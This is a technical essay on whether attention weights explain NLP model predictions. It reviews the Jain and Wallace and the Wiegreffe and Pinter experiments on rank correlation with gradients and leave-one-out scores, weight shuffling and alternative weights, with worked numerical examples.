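# Attention weights as explanations in NLP, and the limits of testing them by rank correlation

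## What are attention weights, and what would make them an explanation?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language, and nearly all current NLP systems are neural networks. These networks split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention combines these vectors in a weighted average, and the network computes new weights for each text. An attention weight is one token's share of that average. The weights in each average are non-negative and sum to 1.

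Attention weights are easy to display because each word has one number. Researchers colour the words of a text by weight, darker for heavier, and many have presented the resulting heatmap as the reason for the network's output. For example, if a network labels a film review negative and the darkest word is "waste", a reader might conclude that "waste" produced the label. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that standard attention weights do not support such conclusions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether weights explain an output depends on what one means by an explanation.

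### From a text to a prediction

Attention came into NLP through machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for each source word and had the network compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation.

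Most of the 2019 experiments used a simpler design, a classifier that forms a single average for the whole text. Its attention layer sits on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the text once from left to right and once from right to left. The computation runs as follows:

1. Each token becomes a vector.
2. The BiLSTM turns these vectors into hidden states h₁, …, hₙ, one per position.
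3. A small trained function gives each hidden state a score, eᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q). Training sets the values of v, W₁ and W₂. The vector q is a query, for example the representation of a question that the network has to answer from the text. A sentiment classifier has no query, so the score depends on hᵢ alone.
4. The softmax function turns scores into weights: αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ)).
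5. The weights give the average c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.
6. An output layer computes the prediction, ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another set of trained numbers and σ squeezes the result into a probability.

If the tokens "film", "drags" and "on" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights.

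A position can have a large attention weight and still have little effect on the output. Position i adds αᵢ × (θ · hᵢ) to the input of σ. Suppose that θ · hᵢ is 0 for "film", −4 for "drags" and −1 for "on". The three positions then add 0, −0.98 and −0.09, and the probability of a positive label is about 0.26. The prediction is negative mainly because of "drags", which has a quarter of the attention, even though "film" has two thirds.

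Attention weights also apply to positions rather than individual words. The weight αᵢ multiplies the hidden state at position i, and the BiLSTM has already mixed the surrounding words into that state. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) note in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that weights over such states are not faithful scores for tokens. Anyone who reads a heatmap as a statement about words ignores this mixing. They are using an attention-based explanation, which gives each input token one score, derived from attention weights and read as that token's importance to the prediction.

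In the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the distance between weights and words grows. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and built a translation model out of attention layers. Every position computes its own query, compares it with a "key" vector from each position, and uses the resulting weights to average a set of "value" vectors:

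Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The original transformer's encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, has six layers, each of which runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel. For a text of 20 tokens, this encoder has 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 attention weights, compared with 20 in the BiLSTM classifier. A transformer therefore has no single weight per token, and getting one requires choosing how to combine thousands of weights. Residual connections also carry each position's vector around every attention step, so information travels along routes that no attention weight describes.

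### Early heatmaps

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took this to show which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word. For "zone économique européenne", the weights matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic" and "européenne" with "European", reversing the English order as a bilingual reader would expect. People can check these alignments because they know which words translate which, but nobody has a comparable reference for how a sentiment classifier weighs the words of a review.

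The claim that attention makes models more interpretable spread anyway. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and included examples. Jain and Wallace list half a dozen papers from 2015 to 2018 that credit attention with interpretability, and quote Li and colleagues from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace add in a footnote that one of them had made such a claim himself. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, still counts interpretability among the advantages of attention, though it claims only "some".

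### Other ways to score a token

Attention weights are a by-product of making a prediction, whereas feature attribution methods are built to score each input's contribution to a prediction. Below, F is the model's output, such as the probability of "negative", and xᵢ is input i. For text, xᵢ is a token's vector, and we combine the scores of its entries into a single score for the token.

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when input i changes slightly. Practitioners often take its absolute value. Input times gradient, xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ, also accounts for the input's size. In a linear model, this product equals the term that input i adds to the output.

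Leave-one-out scores each token by deleting it, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace measure this change as half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If deleting a token lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises that of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.3, the token scores 0.2.

Gradient, input times gradient and leave-one-out can all miss inputs that matter. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1. Its output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. Here the sum is 2, so the gradient is zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. All three methods therefore give both inputs a score of zero, although together the inputs raised the output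 from 0 to 1. The same could happen with a review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", if either word alone is enough for a classifier to label the review negative.

One remedy is to measure the contribution against a baseline input, a neutral starting point such as a text made only of padding tokens, the blank filler that brings texts to equal length. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and add up the gradients along it:

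IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

This method is called integrated gradients. In practice, people approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-input network with a baseline of zeros, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input scores ½.

Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the inputs score ½ and ½. With the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both calculations are correct, but they split different quantities, the first the rise from F(0, 0) and the second the rise from F(1, 0).

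DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also starts from a baseline, which they call a reference. It runs the network on the input and the reference, records how much each internal unit's activation differs between the two runs, and passes the difference in output back through the layers. Its basic rule for nonlinear units divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input, instead of using the slope at one point as the gradient does, so a flat spot no longer blocks the signal. The contributions sum to the change in the network's output, and computing them takes a single backward pass.

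LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and records the model's output on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, limited to a few words so that a person can understand them.

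SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Add the tokens one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as a sum over the sets S of other tokens that may already be present:

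φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ F(S with i) − F(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the tokens in S come before i. Exact computation needs the model's output for every subset of tokens, and 20 tokens have more than a million subsets, so SHAP implementations approximate. One approximation builds on integrated gradients and another on DeepLIFT.

Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive score with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, and an absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. The proof assumes a rule for what the model outputs when tokens are "absent", and different rules give different scores. It also doesn't settle whether to prefer Shapley values or integrated gradients. Sundararajan and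 colleagues compare the two on F = min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum along the whole line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which inputs can be added, gives each input ½ because the output stays at 0 until both are present. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

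Most of these methods produce signed scores, but attention weights have no sign. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. An attention heatmap could give "no fatigue" a large or small weight, but it could not show whether the phrase counts for or against flu.

### Comparing two rankings

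Scores from different methods come in different units, so researchers often compare only the order in which they put the tokens. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of tokens and check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Suppose attention ranks four tokens in the order A, B, C, D and the gradient ranks them A, C, B, D. There are six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on BC, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

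Tau ignores the sizes of the scores. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give the same ranking as weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so tau is 1, even though the first heatmap highlights one word and the second is nearly uniform. Tau also counts every pair of words equally, and in a long text most pairs involve unimportant words. Neely and colleagues use the phrase "agreement as evaluation" for judging an explanation method by how well its rankings correlate with those of other methods.

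### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish the faithfulness of an explanation, such as a heatmap, from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to people.

Jacovi and Goldberg use an extreme example to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that displays a heatmap with every answer, highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A heatmap over nouns and verbs looks sensible, so users accept the correct answers, distrust the others and make better decisions than they would without the system. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They point out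 that any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct answers will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

An explanation can also be informative about a classifier even though it looks absurd as an account of the text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, so the scores pointed to a flaw in the classifier. Readers grading explanations by how reasonable they look would have marked this one down, and the flaw would have stayed hidden.

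Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Words that people mark as "correct" cannot measure it either, because they record what the model should have relied on rather than what it did rely on.

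Jacovi and Goldberg think a heatmap can be tested, because it amounts to a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others. But a heatmap gives each token one number, which suits a model in which tokens contribute independently. It is less suited to a phrase such as "not good", which gets its force from the combination of words. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so they expect counter-examples to turn up against every method. They would replace the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" with degrees of faithfulness, which may vary by model, task and even input.

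### What "attention is explanation" could mean

Much of the argument since 2019 comes from people using the same words to defend and attack different claims. The weakest claim is that attention gives a reason people find convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions that require an explanation only to be a plausible reconstruction of a decision, like the stories people tell about their own past actions. Only human judges can test that claim. Finding a different heatmap for the same prediction does not refute it, since one decision can have several convincing accounts.

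A more technical claim is that attention gives a partial view of the mechanism. This is hard to deny, because the weights are part of the computation, they determine the average, and a person can understand them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept attention as a form of partial transparency on these grounds. But the claim covers only one component, and it leaves open how the model turns words into hidden states and the average into a prediction.

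People who point to the dark word in a heatmap usually mean that the weights rank the inputs by their importance to the prediction, which is a claim about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace reason that if this claim holds, attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance. In their BiLSTM experiments, the weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with gradients and leave-one-out scores. How much this counts against the claim depends on how good those measures are. Jain and Wallace concede that the two measures are insufficient on their own for interpreting a neural model, but defend them as scores whose meaning is at least known.

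The most demanding claim is that the weights give the only ranking compatible with the prediction. Jain and Wallace hold that if different weights would have produced the same output, they are an equally plausible explanation, and the original weights can no longer be called the explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention serves as "an explanation; not *the* explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They do accept that uniqueness has some importance for anyone who wants to understand how the model as a whole gets from input to output. If several very different sets of weights can lead to the same prediction, looking at one set does not show how the model gets there.

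## Do attention weights agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores?

Jain and Wallace expected that faithful attention weights would correlate with other importance measures, and that swapping in very different weights would change the prediction. In their tests on BiLSTM models, neither held consistently. Early critics focused on the swapped weights and objected less to the correlation experiment. Neely and colleagues recount that researchers later used the same correlation comparison in several papers to argue that their own methods were more faithful.

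### The experiment

Jain and Wallace trained models on twelve English datasets. Seven are classification tasks with two labels:

- film reviews, positive or negative, as single sentences (SST) or whole reviews (IMDB)
- tweets that do or do not mention an adverse drug reaction
- newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball
- news articles about business or world affairs
- hospital discharge summaries of patients with or without diabetes, and of patients with chronic or acute anaemia

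Four datasets test question answering. In the CNN task, the model fills in a missing name using a news article. The three bAbI tasks pair short artificial stories with questions such as "Where is Sandra?", and the answer depends on one, two or three sentences of the story. The last dataset, SNLI, tests inference. The model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and the attention weights cover the words of the premise.

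Most of the models used a BiLSTM encoder. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which passes each word's vector through one small layer on its own. In these models the hidden state hᵢ depends on word i alone, while the attention and output layers stay the same. For each test text, they then did the following:

1. Run the trained model and record its attention weights and its prediction.
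2. Compute the gradient of the output for the word at each position, holding the attention weights fixed, and take the absolute value.
3. Compute each word's leave-one-out score.
4. Compute Kendall's tau between attention and the gradients, and between attention and the leave-one-out scores.

The gradient in step 2 is more precisely an input-times-gradient score, because Jain and Wallace take the gradient with respect to the 1 that marks which vocabulary word is at a position.

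Changing a word can affect the prediction by changing both the hidden states in the average and the attention weights. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when computing gradients because they wanted to match what a heatmap displays. Their gradient measures how much the output changes if a word changes slightly while the model pays it the same attention. This leaves out the word's influence through the weights. Leave-one-out scores include that influence, since the model computes new weights for the shortened text, and they gave similar results.

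### Weak correlations in BiLSTM models

The table gives the mean tau for each dataset, or the range across classes where Jain and Wallace report classes separately. The last column gives the share of texts for which the correlation between the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Mean length in tokens | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Significant |
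|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 | 58–59% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 | 99–100% |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 | 74–77% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 | 31–48% |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 | 81–93% |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 | 100% |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% |
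| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 99% |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 46% |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 57% |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 93% |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 | 46–57% |

Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On 20 Newsgroups (the hockey and baseball posts), the BiLSTM's attention and gradients agree on only about 55% of pairs. The averaging encoder's tau of 0.69 on SST corresponds to about 85%.

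Individual texts vary considerably around these means. On SST the standard deviation is about 0.2, so a sentence with a tau of 0.2 is about as common as one with 0.6. Jain and Wallace thought agreement was better where a few words strongly indicate the positive class, as in the drug-reaction and diabetes data. Their averages by class only partly support this. In the drug-reaction tweets, attention correlates better with leave-one-out scores for positives (0.40) than for negatives (0.29), but in the diabetes data, gradients and leave-one-out scores both correlate less well with attention for positives.

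*Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance* (Neely and Schouten, 2020) repeated the experiment on SST and IMDB with new code. It found even lower correlations between attention and gradients, 0.19 to 0.28 on SST and 0.24 to 0.32 on IMDB. The title refers to a further experiment that counted only words with non-zero attention. Agreement there was much higher for one of the two attention types tested, which is relevant to whether unimportant words add noise to tau.

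### Significant but weak

On the longest documents, every correlation is statistically significant, yet tau stays below 0.5. Significance here means only that the two rankings are unlikely to be unrelated, and in a long text even a faint relationship is enough to establish that. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation*, gives the variance of tau for two unrelated rankings of n items:

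Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))

At the usual 5% level, a correlation is significant if its absolute value exceeds 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For a 19-token sentence, the average length in SST, the cut-off is about 0.33. For a 179-token film review it is 0.10, and for a 2,188-token discharge summary it is 0.03. A tau of 0.2 would therefore not be significant in an SST sentence but would be highly significant in a discharge summary, although the rankings agree on 60% of pairs in both cases. The share of significant results mostly reflects document length, as Jain and Wallace point out, so it is weak evidence of whether a heatmap is a good guide to importance.

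### Gradients and leave-one-out agree better with each other

Jain and Wallace compared gradients with leave-one-out directly to check whether correlations of around 0.3 were specific to attention or typical of any pair of importance measures. On average, the tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than the tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. SNLI was the one exception.

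This makes attention the outlier among the three, but the comparison somewhat favors gradients and leave-one-out, because both measure how the output responds when one word changes and the rest stay the same. We would expect them to agree for that reason alone, and they can miss the same important words, as with the review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful". Their agreement makes it less likely that the scores are mostly noise, but it doesn't establish that they identify the words the model relied on.

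### Why the encoder matters

The averaging encoder's correlations are higher than the BiLSTM's on every dataset. With leave-one-out scores, the gap averages about 0.375. Jain and Wallace suspected that the gap arises because a BiLSTM mixes surrounding words into each hidden state.

The algebra of the two models supports this. Write s for the slope of the output function σ, which is the same for every word in a text. With attention fixed, the gradient for word t in an averaging model is

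∂F/∂xₜ = s × αₜ × (θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

The attention weight αₜ is one of the factors, so words with more attention tend to have larger gradients. In a BiLSTM, word t can affect every hidden state, and the gradient adds up all of these routes:

∂F/∂xₜ = s × [α₁(θ · ∂h₁/∂xₜ) + … + αₙ(θ · ∂hₙ/∂xₜ)]

A word with little attention of its own can now have a large gradient, because it affects the output through its neighbours' hidden states. In "film drags on", the attention weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the hidden state at "film" has sensitivities (the terms in round brackets) of 0.3 to "film", 0.6 to "drags" and 0.1 to "on". Suppose also that the sensitivities to these words, in the same order, are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for the state at "drags", and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the state at "on". Without s, the gradients are 0.23 for "film", 0.62 for "drags" and 0.15 for "on". "Drags" ranks first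 by gradient although "film" has two thirds of the attention, and tau between the two rankings is 0.33.

Some of the averaging encoder's high correlation is thus built into the model. This also applies to its correlation with leave-one-out scores, because deleting word t from an averaging model shifts the average c by αₜ/(1 − αₜ) × (c − hₜ). Comparing the encoders is still a useful check that tau can detect a link when the architecture contains one.

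Two later papers tested the encoder hypothesis more directly. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) computed gradient-based importance for hidden states as well as for words. In all their models, both BiLSTMs and transformers, attention correlated notably better with the importance of hidden states than with that of words. They also measured how widely the influence on a single hidden state spreads over the input, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). BiLSTMs with ordinary attention averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a 19-token sentence, influence spread evenly over 15 or 16 words, with none from the others, would score about 0.93.

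Meister and colleagues forced attention weights to be sparse, so that many were exactly zero. On IMDB, they found that the weights' correlation with word importance fell as they increased sparsity. They guess that the network then spreads information across different hidden states.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, changed the encoder instead. They measured how similar a text's hidden states are, using the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. In ordinary LSTMs this ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Training LSTMs with a penalty on similarity lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.24. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of 14 datasets, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.16 to 0.70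 on bAbI 2. It fell on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51. These are Pearson correlations, which use the sizes of the scores and not just their order, so they aren't comparable with the tau values in the table.

I expect similarity between hidden states and mixing of words to be correlated, but they are different properties, and the penalty may have changed the network in other ways. The penalised networks still provide better evidence than the averaging encoder, because they process words in context. Their accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the ordinary LSTM's on every dataset except CNN, where it dropped by five points.

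Dropping context altogether is a worse remedy. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a model that processes each word separately before applying attention. It scored 80% on SST, close to the LSTM's 82%, but only 42% on bAbI 1, where the LSTM scored 99%. bAbI 1 requires tracking who went where, which a model can't do if it processes "Sandra" and "garden" separately.

### How much correlation is enough?

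Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they acknowledge that it is subjective how strong a correlation "should" be for attention to count as a reliable explanation. They argue that attention's poor correlation with more than one measure should give practitioners pause. Others have set a threshold with little more justification. Neely and Schouten cite a 2019 study of program code by Bui and colleagues, who found a mean correlation of 0.65 between attention and the effect of deleting statements, and called it strong.

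The experiment also covers a limited range of models and tasks. Jain and Wallace tried two common ways of scoring attention, with comparable results, but focused on recurrent encoders and left out tasks such as translation, where the output is text. They acknowledge that other attention designs might behave differently.

Wiegreffe and Pinter, who dispute much of the rest of the paper, wrote that they found the correlation experiments convincing. But one of their own results weakens the evidence from 20 Newsgroups, which has the lowest correlations in the table. When they retrained the BiLSTM classifiers with attention frozen so that every position had the same weight, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) went from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. If a model can do without learned attention, its attention weights are a poor test of whether attention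 explains anything.

Some correlations are still low without those two datasets. AG News had fairly typical correlations anyway, and the next lowest correlations with gradients, 0.17 to 0.30, come from question answering. Neely and Schouten describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues (2019) in which models relied on attention more heavily for tasks with paired inputs, such as question answering, than for single-text classification. So the correlations are also low in a kind of task where attention seems to matter.

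Even when the correlation is low, attention weights may still contain useful information about the effects of removing tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that trains a second model to predict these effects from a language model's attention weights. It performed about as well as a method that needs much more computation and removes tokens afresh for every example. But the method has to learn how to use the weights, and it ignores interactions between tokens.

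## Does it matter that different attention weights can give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace open their paper with a negative film review. Their BiLSTM gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with the most attention on "waste". They then found a second set of attention weights for the same review that emphasizes "was" and also gives 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either set of weights as the reason for it is misleading.

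To test how often different attention weights give the same prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the original weights and searched for very different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced the new weights, and ran four tests of their own.

### Shuffling the weights

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ran the trained model and kept its hidden states. They then randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions and recomputed the average and the prediction, repeating this 100 times. In "film drags on", the weight of 0.67 on "film" might move to "on", while every hidden state stays in place.

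They measured the change in the prediction by total variation distance (TVD), as they did for leave-one-out scores. TVD is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, it equals the absolute change in the probability of either class. Each text's result is the median TVD over its 100 shuffles.

For the film review, the median change was 0.006. Jain and Wallace found small changes for many texts, including texts where one position had most of the attention. The clearest exception was the diabetes data, where shuffling often changed the prediction a lot when the model had classified a discharge summary as positive. Jain and Wallace suspect that the predicted probability drops when the few words that strongly indicate diabetes get too little weight.

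Mohankumar and colleagues attribute the small changes to the similarity of hidden states in ordinary LSTMs. If all the hidden states in a text were identical, every set of weights would give the same average. When they repeated the shuffling on the LSTMs they had trained with a penalty on this similarity, the outputs changed much more.

TVD can also understate the effect of shuffling when the model is confident, because the output function σ is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to an input to σ of about 6.2. If shuffling lowers that input to 4.5, the evidence for the positive label falls by more than a quarter, but the probability falls only to 0.989, a TVD of 0.009.

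The effect of shuffling also depends heavily on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models in classification, inference, question answering and translation, and measured how well the models still performed. The scores below are accuracies in percent, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

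| Task | Dataset | Learned weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one text | SST | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| | IMDB | 90.7 | 85.6 |
| | AG News | 96.4 | 95.5 |
| | Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Inference | SNLI | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| | MultiNLI | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| Question answering | CNN | 63.4 | 8.6 |
| | bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1 | 28.3 |
| | bAbI, three supporting sentences | 92.8 | 26.1 |
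| Translation | Multi30k | 31.3 | 1.6 |

Shuffling lowered these classifiers' performance by 1 to 8 points, but it left the inference models doing no better than guessing among three labels. Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by how the models compute the weights. In a single-text classifier, a position's score depends only on its own hidden state, so they regard attention there as a gate that scales each state. In the other tasks, the score also depends on something else, such as the question. They conclude that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning in the paired tasks but not in single-text classification.

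The second half of that conclusion seems too strong, since a gate that gives one word more weight and another less still affects the prediction. The large drops are also less informative than they look. In these inference and question-answering models, the hypothesis or question influences the output only through the attention weights, because the output layer receives only the weighted average of the premise or story. Shuffling the weights therefore removes the information they carry about the hypothesis or question, so we should expect the model to fail. This failure confirms that the weights matter, but it doesn't show that the word with the largest weight is the most important.

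### Searching for very different weights

Shuffling tries a random sample of alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the most extreme ones. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let μ be the average of the two sets, position by position. Then

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ μ) + ½ KL(β ‖ μ), where KL(α ‖ μ) = α₁ ln(α₁/μ₁) + … + αₙ ln(αₙ/μₙ)

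KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no position has weight in both sets.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for several sets of weights that were as far as possible from the original and from each other, while changing the prediction by a TVD of at most 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. They enforced this limit with a heavy penalty and recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within it.

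For many texts the result was close to 0.69, so almost completely different weights gave almost the same prediction. Diabetes was again an exception, where the search found only weights fairly close to the originals for the positive summaries. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for alternatives to be harder to find when a single word dominates the heatmap, with many counter-examples in every dataset.

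The "film drags on" example shows how such weights arise. The values of θ · hᵢ were 0, −4 and −1, and the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave a probability of about 0.256. If "film" instead gets no weight, "drags" gets 0.02 and "on" gets 0.98, the input to σ is −4 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.98 = −1.06, and the probability is about 0.257. The JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.50, and the darkest word changes from "film" to "on".

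In a two-class model, the weights have to satisfy only two equations to preserve the prediction exactly. They must sum to 1, and the weighted average of the θ · hᵢ values must stay the same. An IMDB review of average length has 179 weights, so they can vary in 177 dimensions as long as none goes below zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point and say it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights they were looking for.

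Some of the alternative weights are also less strange than they first appear. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example from the bAbI data in which the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The original weights favour the second "garden" and the alternative weights favour the first, with almost no change in output. Chaszczewicz describes the first "garden" as irrelevant to the question. That is true for a human reader, but the correct answer is just the word "garden", and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the search for alternative weights had merely picked another occurrence of the right kind of word.

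### Weights that no model produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that the model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they didn't show that any single model would produce all the alternatives. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on these alternative weights as explanations, because the model does not produce them. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternatives might be unlikely under the attention layer.

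A similar dispute arose over transformers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that a head's weights cannot be recovered from its output when the text is long relative to the size of the head's vectors. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replies that the proof ignores how the head computes its weights. When the analysis includes queries and keys, whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors.

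How much the objection matters depends on what one wants to learn from the experiment. Setting attention weights by hand is a legitimate way to test how sensitive the output is to them, and Jain and Wallace's results show that it is often insensitive when the hidden states stay fixed. But the results don't establish that the alternative weights explain the prediction as well as the original ones. To establish that, Wiegreffe and Pinter require an alternative model that computes its own attention weights consistently for every text.

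### Uniform weights and random seeds

Before looking for different attention weights that gave the same predictions, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the models needed attention by retraining them with uniform weights on six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. On the diabetes data, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On AG News and 20 Newsgroups it barely fell, so they excluded both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case.

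However, retraining lets the rest of the network compensate. Vashishth and colleagues compared retraining with uniform weights against imposing uniform weights on a model that was already trained. On IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with retraining and by 6.3 without it. A trained model can therefore depend on weights that another model could do without. On AG News, both drops were below one point, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's decision to exclude that dataset.

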